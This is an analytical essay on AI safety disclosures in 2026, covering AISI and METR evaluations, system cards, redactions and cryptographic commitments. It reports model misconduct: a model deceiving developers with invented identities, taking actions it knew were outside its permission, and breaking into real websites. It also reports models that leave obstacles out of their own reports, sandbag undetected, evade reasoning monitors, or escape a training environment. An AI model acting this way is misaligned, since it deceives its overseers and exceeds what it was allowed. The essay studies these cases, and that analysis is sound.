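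AISI got the opposite ranking. On the day OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, AISI published a test of unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people rely on. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of its simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on a smaller set. GPT-6 Astra sometimes invented identities to deceive developers. In some runs it continued after AISI had told it that anything not on a list was out of bounds, and it sometimes noted that an action was outside its permission before taking it.

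Both sets of results can be accurate. OpenAI made a special effort to teach Astra to respect limits, then designed its test around the Hugging Face breach. Astra may have learned to behave well in situations like that one but less well in others. Ability may also explain part of AISI's result, because a model must be both willing and able to complete an attack, and a weaker model could score lower because its attempts fail. AISI also ran the models without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and its tests caused no harm outside the simulation.

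Still, AISI's result is hard to reconcile with a general claim that Astra stays within its authorised scope. OpenAI's evidence supports the narrower claim that Astra stayed within scope in the situations OpenAI tested.

### Did GPT-6.2 Astra meet the bar?

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, about two months after withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. Jain's September statement gives two standards to check the newer model against, scope and honest reporting.

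The published results suggest that the new model stays within scope about as well as GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. OpenAI found that the two models performed about equally well on most alignment tests, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* adds that the new model took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. The new model's reports on its own work were worse, because they were more likely than GPT-6 Astra's to leave out obstacles it knew about, such as a missing file. OpenAI says that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions, but customers who use the model elsewhere may not get the benefit.

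So OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with a weakness in one of the two areas for which it had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. This does not show that OpenAI lowered its standard, because omitting an obstacle may be much less serious than whatever GPT-6.1 Astra did, and that model had also failed on scope. But OpenAI never said what score would meet its standard, and the public has no results for GPT-6.1 Astra to compare with those for GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI may have been right to release the newer model, but its published evidence doesn't establish that the model passed the test that GPT-6.1 Astra failed.

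In September, OpenAI (2026) updated some of its alignment tests and added GPT-6 Astra's scores on the new versions to that model's system card. A reader who compares GPT-6.2 Astra's scores with GPT-6 Astra's launch-day scores could mistake a change in the tests for a difference between the models.

### When models can tell they are being tested

OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of knowing that it was in a test. This weakens most evidence about conduct, for the same reason that a driving examiner learns little about how a candidate drives alone. If a model suspects a test in a share a of cases, then

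rate of bad conduct in tests = a × (rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − a) × (rate when it does not)

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases when it thinks the situation is real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test 90% of the time, testers will see it misbehave in 1% of cases. If its successor suspects a test 99% of the time, testers will see misbehaviour in only 0.1% of cases. The new model will look ten times better, although its conduct in real use is the same. When a more suspicious model only matches the old one's scores, as GPT-6.2 Astra roughly did, its real conduct could be somewhat worse. Testers can't simply correct for this, because a model can suspect a test without writing that down. thezvi thinks that GPT-6 Astra already recognised many tests silently.

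An experiment in Anthropic's August report shows that the effect can be large. Researchers trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek high scores by any means, including cheating, then gave it coding tasks that it could not complete honestly. It cheated significantly less when they presented the task as a test for cheating, and it often reasoned that passing meant not cheating. Presenting the task this way made no significant difference to the model before this training. The result shows that a model can learn to pass a conduct test without having good conduct, but not that Anthropic's public models behave this way, because Anthropic had deliberately made this one worse.

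The bias can also make a model look less safe than it is. AISI warned that Astra might have recognised some of its supply-chain tests as simulations, and the model sometimes justified an attack as harmless. A model that believes nothing is real may take risks it would avoid elsewhere. That possibility is only partly reassuring, because the models in the Hugging Face breach were also taking a test when they broke into a real company.

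Awareness of being tested can also make tests of ability unreliable, if a model underperforms on purpose. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform, OpenAI's monitors did not detect that the model was doing so. A company that relies on a low score to show that a model is safe also needs a reason to believe that the score reflects the model's full ability.

Tests can also miss rare behaviour, even when a model does not detect that it is being tested. thezvi recounts that Anthropic's models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times during one evaluation, and that this led to three incidents in which they broke into real websites. Anthropic did not notice until events at OpenAI prompted a large review of past tests. If each incident came from a single run, the rate was about one in 47,000, and a set of 1,000 equally realistic tests would have had about a 2% chance of revealing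 the behaviour.

After incidents of this kind, Anthropic raised its rating for the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty, and thought its arguments probably still supported the old rating. thezvi would have leaned toward "medium". According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an independent commentary, none of the company's four main ratings went above "low".

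Companies can avoid some of these problems by monitoring models during real work, where there is no test to recognise. Much of this monitoring relies on the model's written reasoning, which is useful only if it reflects what the model is thinking. If the system that rewards the model during training also has access to this reasoning, the model may learn to write what earns a reward instead. Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally given the reward system this access for several models, affecting an estimated 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It believes the mistake made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially less useful for monitoring. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading such monitoring in some tests.

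Monitoring has to cover all use, just as filters do. Anthropic acknowledged in August that its monitoring still missed some employees and some work on very sensitive systems. In one case, an unmonitored agent started other agents without the usual restrictions, and the company noticed only because one of those agents deleted other people's jobs, apparently by accident. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that Anthropic has since extended monitoring to most other internal use of its strongest models as agents. The company has also asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with weaker cyber safeguards to commit to a set of safety practices.

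## Have public accounts fallen behind what companies have internally?

A system card can be accurate when a company publishes it and still describe a model that the company's staff have already replaced with a newer one. The public then has to judge the company's safety rationale against what a months-old model can do.

### Why a lag arises

Every report has a cut-off date. Anthropic's second risk report, published on 14 August 2026, covers the models the company had on 15 July. If the next report takes the full six months that Anthropic's policy allows, a reader in early February 2027 will be relying on information nearly seven months old. If progress is now twice as fast as before, that period would include more than a year of progress at the old rate. System cards provide some of the missing information, but companies mostly write them for models that customers will use.

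Companies also use their strongest models internally before anyone else can try them, and they never release some of them. Much outside testing is still timed to public releases. METR published evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Claude Opus 5.5 in September, both as pre-launch checks. But METR had argued in January 2025 that such checks were inadequate for managing the risk, because a model can be dangerous before its public release. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face had not been released.

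Safety policies lag because companies write them for the abilities they foresee. For instance, Anthropic's policy did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview. Tests also become outdated. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company kept its "low" rating for the risk from automated research, but with noticeably less confidence than before, because its best tests had saturated.

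A change of pace is especially hard to spot early. It takes several models after the change to tell a steeper trend from one unusually good model, and outsiders see fewer of them. Even specialists were surprised by the speed-up in 2026. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial one, and the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast only 1.15 to 1.3 times the old pace for the year.

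### Anthropic's August report, in two versions

The best-documented lag is in public accounts of how fast Anthropic's own research is moving. The company's policy has an early-warning threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that by the time AI reaches this threshold, Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring all activity inside its AI development. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) So it matters a good deal whether the company judges that it has reached the threshold.

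In the public report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a LessWrong essay about the report, points out that Anthropic's results showed capabilities growing faster than a straight-line trend. A careful reader could therefore tell that capability growth had sped up, but not how close Anthropic was to its threshold.

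METR also read a private version. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was a speed-up of just below 2, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

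Anthropic kept training new models while METR was working. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the dates for three unreleased models, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4.

| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | Anthropic finishes training Model 2 |
| 15 July | Cut-off for the models in the August risk report |
| 12 August | METR starts its investigation at Anthropic |
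| 14 August | Anthropic publishes the report: "not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August to October | Anthropic finishes Model 3, then Model 4 |
| 12 September | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls on the industry to slow down |
| 29 October | METR ends its investigation |
| 5 November | METR publishes its assessment and its review of the August report |
| 9 November | Anthropic judges in a system card that Claude Mythos 5.2 has not met the threshold |
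| 10 November | Anthropic declares in a securities filing that the company has met it |

### What METR criticised

METR's two documents of 5 November cover different dates. The review covers the August report and the models of 15 July. In it, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but wrote that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, a syndicated Associated Press story. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". It also thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its threshold by July.

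This doesn't make the August sentence false. The estimate of 1.97 is less than two, and Anthropic thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher. But nobody can measure the pace of research to within a few hundredths, so an honest summary would have said that Anthropic couldn't tell whether the pace was above or below two. Anthropic came close to admitting this in the private version but published only the more reassuring half.

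The other document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), describes the situation three months later. Most METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. That finding doesn't by itself show that the August report was wrong, because Anthropic finished two of the unreleased models after the report's cut-off. The evidence against the August wording is the private version and the figure of 1.97.

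### How firm is the doubling?

METR's main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval makes the result look more certain than it is. According to Brinsa, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Different assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. METR wrote that it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. It also relied on records and about 15 interviews, and did not try the unreleased models itself.

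The philosopher Toby Ord raised the strongest objection Rodriguez found. Claude Mythos came from a much bigger training run than earlier models, and a bigger run usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, Ord gets a speed-up of only about 1.4 times. Scores kept climbing after that jump in newer internal models, which makes a one-off jump a less likely explanation. thezvi never believed in the single jump but concedes that someone who looks only at public models can make a case for it.

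Anthropic's own figures show the effect of leaving out internal models. Its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had reported a speed-up of 1.7 times. METR's figure was 1.9, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) relays METR's explanation that this is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. The difference is well within the margin of error, but someone without those models would also have had less reason to reject Ord's reading.

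Another AI safety researcher, Buck Shlegeris, replied to Ord that the test scores were only the part of METR's reasoning that Anthropic hadn't redacted, not the main reason for its conclusion. That may be true, but readers would have to trust evidence they can't see. A public check by the economist Karthik Tadepalli is more useful to them. He expected to cast doubt on METR's result but ended up convinced by it.

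The figure may still be too high. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make its later progress look faster by comparison. Its speed-up also looks smaller when measured against other companies' models, and METR thinks Anthropic may partly have been catching up. However, METR also saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further, and that the index sometimes understates growth in real-world impact.

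The cause is less certain than the speed-up. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, though other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. The timing is evidence for AI's role, because the trend steepened at about the time Claude became able to write code alone for hours. But a trend can steepen for other reasons. The acceleration Epoch AI found on three of four measures of AI capability seemed to come from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

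### Benchmarks, research, code and productivity

Much of the public argument mixes up four quantities, and Anthropic's figures for them range from less than two to twelve.

| Quantity | Figure for Anthropic | Main weakness as a measure of research speed |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in benchmark scores | 1.9 times the earlier rate | Covers tasks that are easy to grade |
| Speed-up of research due to AI | Less than 2 in August | Depends on a guess about progress without AI |
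| Code | Claude writes a "large majority"; staff merge 8 times as much per day | More code need not mean more discoveries |
| Self-reported productivity | About 12 times in October | Staff gave quick, informal answers |

The first two quantities can fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Suppose progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. AI alone then makes progress 1.8 times as fast, and people, money and luck supply the rest. A company could truthfully report that AI had not doubled the speed of its research, even though its models were improving twice as fast as before. Anthropic's threshold applies to the overall pace, provided that automation plausibly explains much of the change, so a figure of 1.8 for AI alone would not keep the company below it.

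The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to speed. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) described this share as a "large majority", citing the August report. But if engineers let Claude write 90% of their code and then spend the time they saved checking it, they work no faster. The amount of code is a slightly better guide. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that under standard economic models, this increase implies that coding tools had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He assumed that a line of code was as useful and as concise as before, and noted that others at METR disagreed with him.

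A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Kwa's note points out that if coding took half of a researcher's time and every result needed a fixed amount of other work, then even instant coding could only double the number of results, and the amount of code with it. The amount of code rose eightfold, so at least one of these assumptions must be wrong. Researchers may have found ways to replace slow thinking with many quick experiments, which would be a real gain, or they may be writing a lot of code that they would not have bothered with before.

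The twelvefold figure comes from polls on Slack, a workplace chat service, in which staff voted with emoji. It was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Even if every answer was accurate, a gain on part of the work is not a gain on all of it. If AI speeds up a share f of the work by a factor of s and leaves the rest alone, then

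overall speed-up = 1/((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI makes 60% of the work six times faster, the work as a whole goes 1/(0.4 + 0.1), or 2.0, times as fast. Doubling the gain to twelvefold raises that only to about 2.2. Even infinitely fast AI would raise it only to 2.5, because the other 40%, such as waiting for a training run or deciding what to try next, would take as long as before. The 60% is invented, but the pattern is general. Progress therefore speeds up much more when AI takes over new kinds of work than when it gets faster at the old ones. That is why METR paid attention to early signs of autonomous research, although it understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training.

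Staff may have meant that they were twelve times as productive at their whole job, in which case the formula would not justify the figure. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains what such a claim would mean for an earlier estimate of four times. Anthropic would have to value its AI tools as much as having staff who, without those tools, did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research thought this very unlikely.

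### Anthropic's reply and the threshold declaration

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, replied to METR the day it published. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his post. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He defended the redactions and promised a company report on the speed of progress and where Anthropic stood against its policy. He did not mention METR's criticism of the August wording.

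Five days later, Anthropic gave part of the answer in an amended securities filing. It declared that it had met the threshold, but explained that this judgment rested on the models it expected to build and its "overall rate of progress", not on the performance of its current models.

In its November filing, Anthropic forecast a doubling but didn't say it had observed one, so the filing isn't an admission that the August report was wrong. If Anthropic had said it had observed a doubling over the previous year, its "not yet" in August would have been hard to defend. But a company can be below the threshold in August, still be unsure in November whether it has crossed, and be confident that its next models will cross it.

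But Anthropic's policy counts the threshold as met if the company has doubled the old pace or expects to soon. The version with that rule dates from July, so Anthropic's expectations matter as well as what it had measured by August. It already thought it plausible that it had passed a factor of two, and its models' abilities were growing at an increasing rate. If it also expected to double the old pace soon, it should arguably have declared the threshold met in August under its own rule, even if every figure in the report was right. Anthropic does make such predictions, since METR saw forecasts for a future model during its investigation, but nothing published shows what it expected in mid-July.

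On the public evidence, the August report understated how close Anthropic was to the threshold, and it was out of date by November. It is still unclear whether its conclusion was wrong when Anthropic published it. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a comment quoted by thezvi, writing that, from her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy, the company appeared to have already crossed the threshold.

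There is little sign that Anthropic tried to hide the problem from everyone. It arranged METR's investigation before publishing the August report, showed METR the private version, and let METR say publicly that the published version fell short. The correction still took twelve weeks. In August, Anthropic protected its models' weights to a standard that does not cover attacks by states, while its plans for the threshold call for security against the best-resourced hackers. Rodriguez notes that in the filing the company committed only to evaluating the implications. An earlier declaration would have raised the question of when that security would be ready at an earlier date.

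### Other evidence of stronger internal models

METR's work is good evidence that Anthropic had models in October that were better than any it had released, because METR saw the models' scores and the dates on which staff could start using them. Companies can also get more out of the same model than an ordinary customer can, because they can spend vastly more computing power on a task, as the forecaster Peter Wildeford points out. A list of models would not show this part of the gap.

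OpenAI revealed a gap of its own on 6 October, when it posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that the company withdrew three of them over a sign error. The model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), so it made headway on roughly one in eleven. Outsiders can check the results without access to the model by reading the proofs, and about 45% of the papers came with code that lets a computer verify them. The manuscripts are weaker evidence of how far ahead the model was, because measuring that would require giving a public model the same problems and computing budget.

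Neither case shows that the internal models were dangerous. Axios made that claim on 24 November in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026), reporting that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. It also reported that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

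OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. These replies are consistent with the Axios report but don't confirm its details.

On-the-record sources support parts of the report. METR documented Anthropic's stronger models, and OpenAI has disclosed that a research model escaped from an offline training environment in September. METR also lists two three-week exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which outside testers attacked the internal monitoring meant to catch such behaviour and found several new vulnerabilities each time. The rest of the report relies on unnamed employees. Outsiders can't tell how many people "many" refers to, whether those people worked with the models in question, or how the models behaved in the tests they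 had in mind. Employees are well placed to know about such problems, but those who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues.

Axios also reported that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Without a public release, which is what usually prompts a system card, outsiders would have to rely on periodic risk reports for regular information about the strongest models.

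## What does disclosure settle, and what does it leave open?

Companies choose most of what goes into a system card or risk report, so readers have to decide what to infer from what is missing. In 1981 two economists, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, separately argued that buyers should be able to infer poor quality from a seller's silence. Suppose sellers know the quality of their goods and can prove it for free, and buyers pay an average price for anything without proof. Sellers of above-average goods will then prove their quality to get a better price. This lowers the average quality of the unproven goods, and with it the price buyers will pay, so the best of the remaining sellers will prove their quality too. This continues until only sellers of the worst goods have nothing to gain from proof.

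If this worked perfectly for AI, outsiders could assume the worst whenever a company left out a test result. It works only partly, because proof is often expensive and sometimes impossible.

### When silence means little

Suppose that the quality of companies (here, how safe their models are) runs evenly from 0 to 1, that outsiders value each company at the quality they expect, and that proving quality costs c. If every company below some cutoff x stays silent, outsiders value the silent ones at their average, x/2. A company exactly at the cutoff does equally well either way, so

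x − c = x/2, which gives x = 2c

Only companies above 2c disclose. If c is 0.1, the bottom fifth stay silent, and silence is still a bad sign. If c is 0.3, 60% stay silent, including some companies that are better than average. If c is 0.5 or more, nobody discloses, and outsiders learn nothing from silence.

Disclosure can seriously harm AI companies. Details of an unfixed software flaw help attackers, and details of a training method help rivals. Vague statements are also safer for a company, because investors and regulators can sue over a precise one that turns out to be false.

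The drawbacks of disclosure depend on what the company claims. A company that says its model is too weak to help make weapons can usually publish the low scores at little risk, but one that withholds a model as dangerous may have evidence that would be dangerous to publish. It is therefore more suspicious when a company claims inability without publishing scores than when it withholds a model without giving details.

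The argument also fails if outsiders can't verify what a company discloses, because a company with an unsafe model can make the same reassuring statement as everyone else. It fails too if outsiders don't know that there is something to disclose, because they won't notice a company's silence about an accident they have never heard of.

This last problem affects even unusually frank reports. The blogger thezvi was impressed that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report included alarming things the company did not have to disclose, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". These disclosures are some evidence of candour, since a company that cared only about its image would not have mentioned its missing biology filters. But readers cannot check whether Anthropic left out something worse.

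### What an outsider can verify

| Form of disclosure | What an outsider can check | What the outsider still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Bare statement | The wording and the date | Everything else |
| System card | Whether the published scores support the conclusion | The scores, and the choice of which ones to publish |
| Reviewer with private access | Whether another organisation agrees, and how strongly | The reviewer's judgment and independence |
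| Government test | Results from testers the company does not employ | That the government tested the right version and would publish unwelcome results |
| Cryptographic commitment | That a document existed by a certain date and has not changed since | That the document is true |

The best independent evidence about Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability came from the UK government's AISI, which ran its own tests and published the scores. But when a government gives no evidence, its claims are no easier to check than a company's. For example, when the US government shut down Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its letter gave no technical details.

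A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope. The company takes a document, adds a random string, and runs both through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short code:

code = H(document, random string)

A developer can commit to a document without revealing it by running the document and a random string through a hash function and publishing only the resulting code. Later it publishes the document and the string, and anyone can run the function again and check whether the codes match. Changing one comma in the document would produce a completely different code. With a good function and a 256-bit code, finding two documents that share a code would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, which is far beyond any computer. The random string stops people from working out what a short document contains by testing guesses against the code.

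The hashes that Anthropic published for some of the unfixed flaws Mythos Preview had found were commitments of this kind. Anthropic promised to release the underlying documents within 135 days of reporting each flaw, so the documents for any flaw reported by the announcement on 7 April 2026 were due by 20 August. The hashes prevented Anthropic from inventing these flaws afterwards or rewriting its account of them.

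The codes could not confirm Anthropic's headline claim, though. They covered only a fraction of the thousands of flaws it said the model had found, and a code can't show whether a model or a person found a flaw. Readers also need to count the codes a company never opens, because it could commit to a hundred documents and release only the forty that turned out well.

Companies could use the same method for safety tests. Before running a test, a company could commit to the score thresholds that would change its decision, then publish the thresholds with the results. Outsiders would then know that the company had not moved the thresholds after seeing the scores, and developers could not have trained the model to score just below a published threshold.

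### Audit cards

An outside review is hard to interpret if readers don't know what the reviewer saw or who paid for it. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes that every evaluation report include this information. An audit card covers who the auditors are, what they evaluated and how, their access and resources, the integrity of the process (how the company or agency chose the auditors and how they were paid), and any independent review. The card should also justify the auditors' choices and state their assumptions and the limits of their findings.

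Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports, written by developers or outsiders from 2023 to early 2025, on a scale from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The reports averaged 1.25 for describing what was evaluated and 1.15 for describing how, but only 0.35 for access and 0.15 for integrity. Seven reports gave at least minimal information about access and three about integrity, but none covered either comprehensively.

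The low average is partly unsurprising, since a developer testing its own model may seem to have little to report about choosing auditors. But the six reports from AISI and METR also got zero for integrity. The scores measure only how thoroughly a report describes the process, so a report could get full marks for stating that nobody had reviewed it and explaining why.

METR has since published much of what an audit card would contain. It is funded by donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy, and according to ETV Bharat it does not accept payment for its assessments. METR's *Updates* page reports that it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It is therefore unlikely to soften a review for money. But companies give it access to models and free use of them, which it needs for its research. It has more reason to worry about losing that access, since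 a company that dislikes a review can refuse the next one.

### METR's terms from 2025 to 2026

| Review | What METR saw | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5, 2025 | The model and OpenAI's answers to a checklist | OpenAI reviewed the text, and METR redacted some details |
| Anthropic's first sabotage report, October 2025 | The unredacted report, an internal critique and answers to a checklist | Anthropic reviewed the text under a nondisclosure agreement and changed nothing |
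| Four companies' internal models, early 2026 | The strongest internal models, including their raw reasoning | No approval of the final report, but companies could redact their own information or leave silently |
| Research section of Anthropic's February risk report, May 2026 | Some unpublished evidence | Anthropic marked no redactions, but kept much of the evidence unpublished |
| Pace of Anthropic's research, November 2026 | Scores of unreleased models, internal records and staff interviews | Anthropic could redact any non-public information |

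The early redactions were minor. Lucas Sato of METR listed what was redacted from the GPT-5 evaluation, including wording from the checklist and some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and said that none of it affected METR's conclusions or tone. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) compared Anthropic's full report with the public version and found the redactions small, clearly marked and reasonable. METR also asked Anthropic to summarise the redacted evidence behind two comparisons that mattered to the argument, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4 with Opus 4.1. The final report described what kind of evidence METR had seen but kept the details redacted, which METR thought appropriate.

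That review shows how private access can lead a company to correct its claims. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide its intentions. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An earlier draft of METR's review had listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version listed three and nine. Readers got a better report from Anthropic but saw fewer of the problems METR had found in the original.

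METR still depended heavily on Anthropic's honesty. It could not directly verify the company's estimates of the effective computing power used for different models, and it acknowledged that its methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to manipulate the review.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave up the right to approve the final text of the four-company exercise, but METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes concessions made to them. Any company could have withdrawn without the public learning of it, until it approved the use of its private information. METR mentioned redactions only if it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to the assessment, and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. Leaving out a weak claim is often just good editing,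 though a critic might call these choices self-censorship. The right to withdraw silently is more worrying, because a company with something to hide could use it and readers would draw no conclusion from its absence.

Anthropic's February risk report, which METR reviewed in May, had no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but relied substantially on non-public evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that the reviewers did not assess whether it was appropriate to leave this evidence out.

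In October 2026 Anthropic offered better terms to METR, an outside evaluator. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported that six METR employees had received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may publicly object to them without revealing the redacted content.

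Only METR had access this broad. Anthropic's other partnerships are at an early stage, and one partner, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Earlier the same week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. That fear is reasonable, since METR had itself disclosed two security incidents that year, including the theft of a key to public models. METR believed that the attackers got no sensitive information. Companies also still choose their own reviewers, and better publication rights would not change that.

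### The redactions of November 2026

METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up began before the October arrangement and had separate terms. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk, but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Anthropic told METR that it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In a post reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said the details were removed because they were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but thought Anthropic had made the right decision.

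Both reasons are plausible, and they are hard to separate, because anything that helps a rival catch up costs Anthropic money and, in its view, makes the world less safe. The safety reason is stronger for withholding training methods than for withholding evidence that only shows how fast Anthropic is moving. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redacted material included the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers who doubted that the acceleration could continue would most want to see this analysis, but it could also plausibly show a rival which obstacles Anthropic had overcome.

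METR used its right to say whether its findings depended on redacted evidence, and published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. The table is much better than a silent omission because readers know roughly how much is missing. But METR wrote that the public had to rely on its judgment more than it considered ideal, and Infobae reports that METR admitted the document does not achieve transparency about the evidence.

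Readers lose more from the redactions here because the hidden evidence was ambiguous. If a reviewer has seen a clear result, readers lose little by accepting a summary. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them. Other experts might have read the evidence differently, but they couldn't see it.

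Anthropic could reduce this drawback by first publishing a cryptographic hash of the full report, then releasing the report later, once its secrets were out of date. The hash would let readers confirm that the report had not been changed in the meantime. Outsiders could then check how well METR had summarised what it saw, and so how far to trust the next redacted review, though this would not help anyone judge the company's pace in 2026.

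### A secret weakness in cryptography

On 5 December 2026, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* said that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first. They withheld the evidence from the public, naming no algorithms and keeping their methods secret. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the newer American standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers, were not affected.

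Outsiders would have had little reason to believe this on the companies' word alone, since both benefit from a reputation for powerful models. But governments were already acting on it. On 2 December the US National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to the newer standards. The Record then reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery was new, valid and concerned algorithms now in use. The agency saw no immediate threat.

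The British confirmation is good evidence, but it is not fully independent because the US government had briefed the agency. Mathematical arguments are easier to verify than most safety evidence, because a competent reader can check them without trusting the author. Both companies also brought forward their own switch to the first half of 2027, which they would have had less reason to do if they doubted the findings.

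The claim is therefore very probably true, although the public evidence doesn't show how serious the weaknesses are. Secrecy is easy to defend here, because attackers would know where to look from an algorithm's name alone. But secrecy leaves a bank or hospital unable to tell whether its systems are affected. Bitcoin's price fell sharply after the news, even though the Financial Times reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

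Commitments suit a case like this because the companies could publish a code for each proof without revealing anything useful to an attacker. Once the world had switched standards, the companies could open the commitments to show exactly what they had known in December.

### Reports that arrive late

Good evidence is much less useful if it is published after people have already had to rely on the system. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish the safety results until weeks later. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* pointed out that during those weeks, outsiders could not tell whether Google had done any safety testing. Google had promised the Biden White House to publish reports for all significant new public models. Some people argued that this promise did not require a report on launch day, so Google may not have broken it. OpenAI did not publish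 a system card for GPT-4.1.

A reader in April 2025 who followed Grossman and Milgrom in treating silence as a sign of bad results would have been too harsh, because Google concluded that Gemini was below the capability levels it considers dangerous. But the model card, published weeks after customers began using Gemini, also disclosed that the model had passed an early-warning threshold for hacking. There is no evidence that Google delayed the card to hide this.

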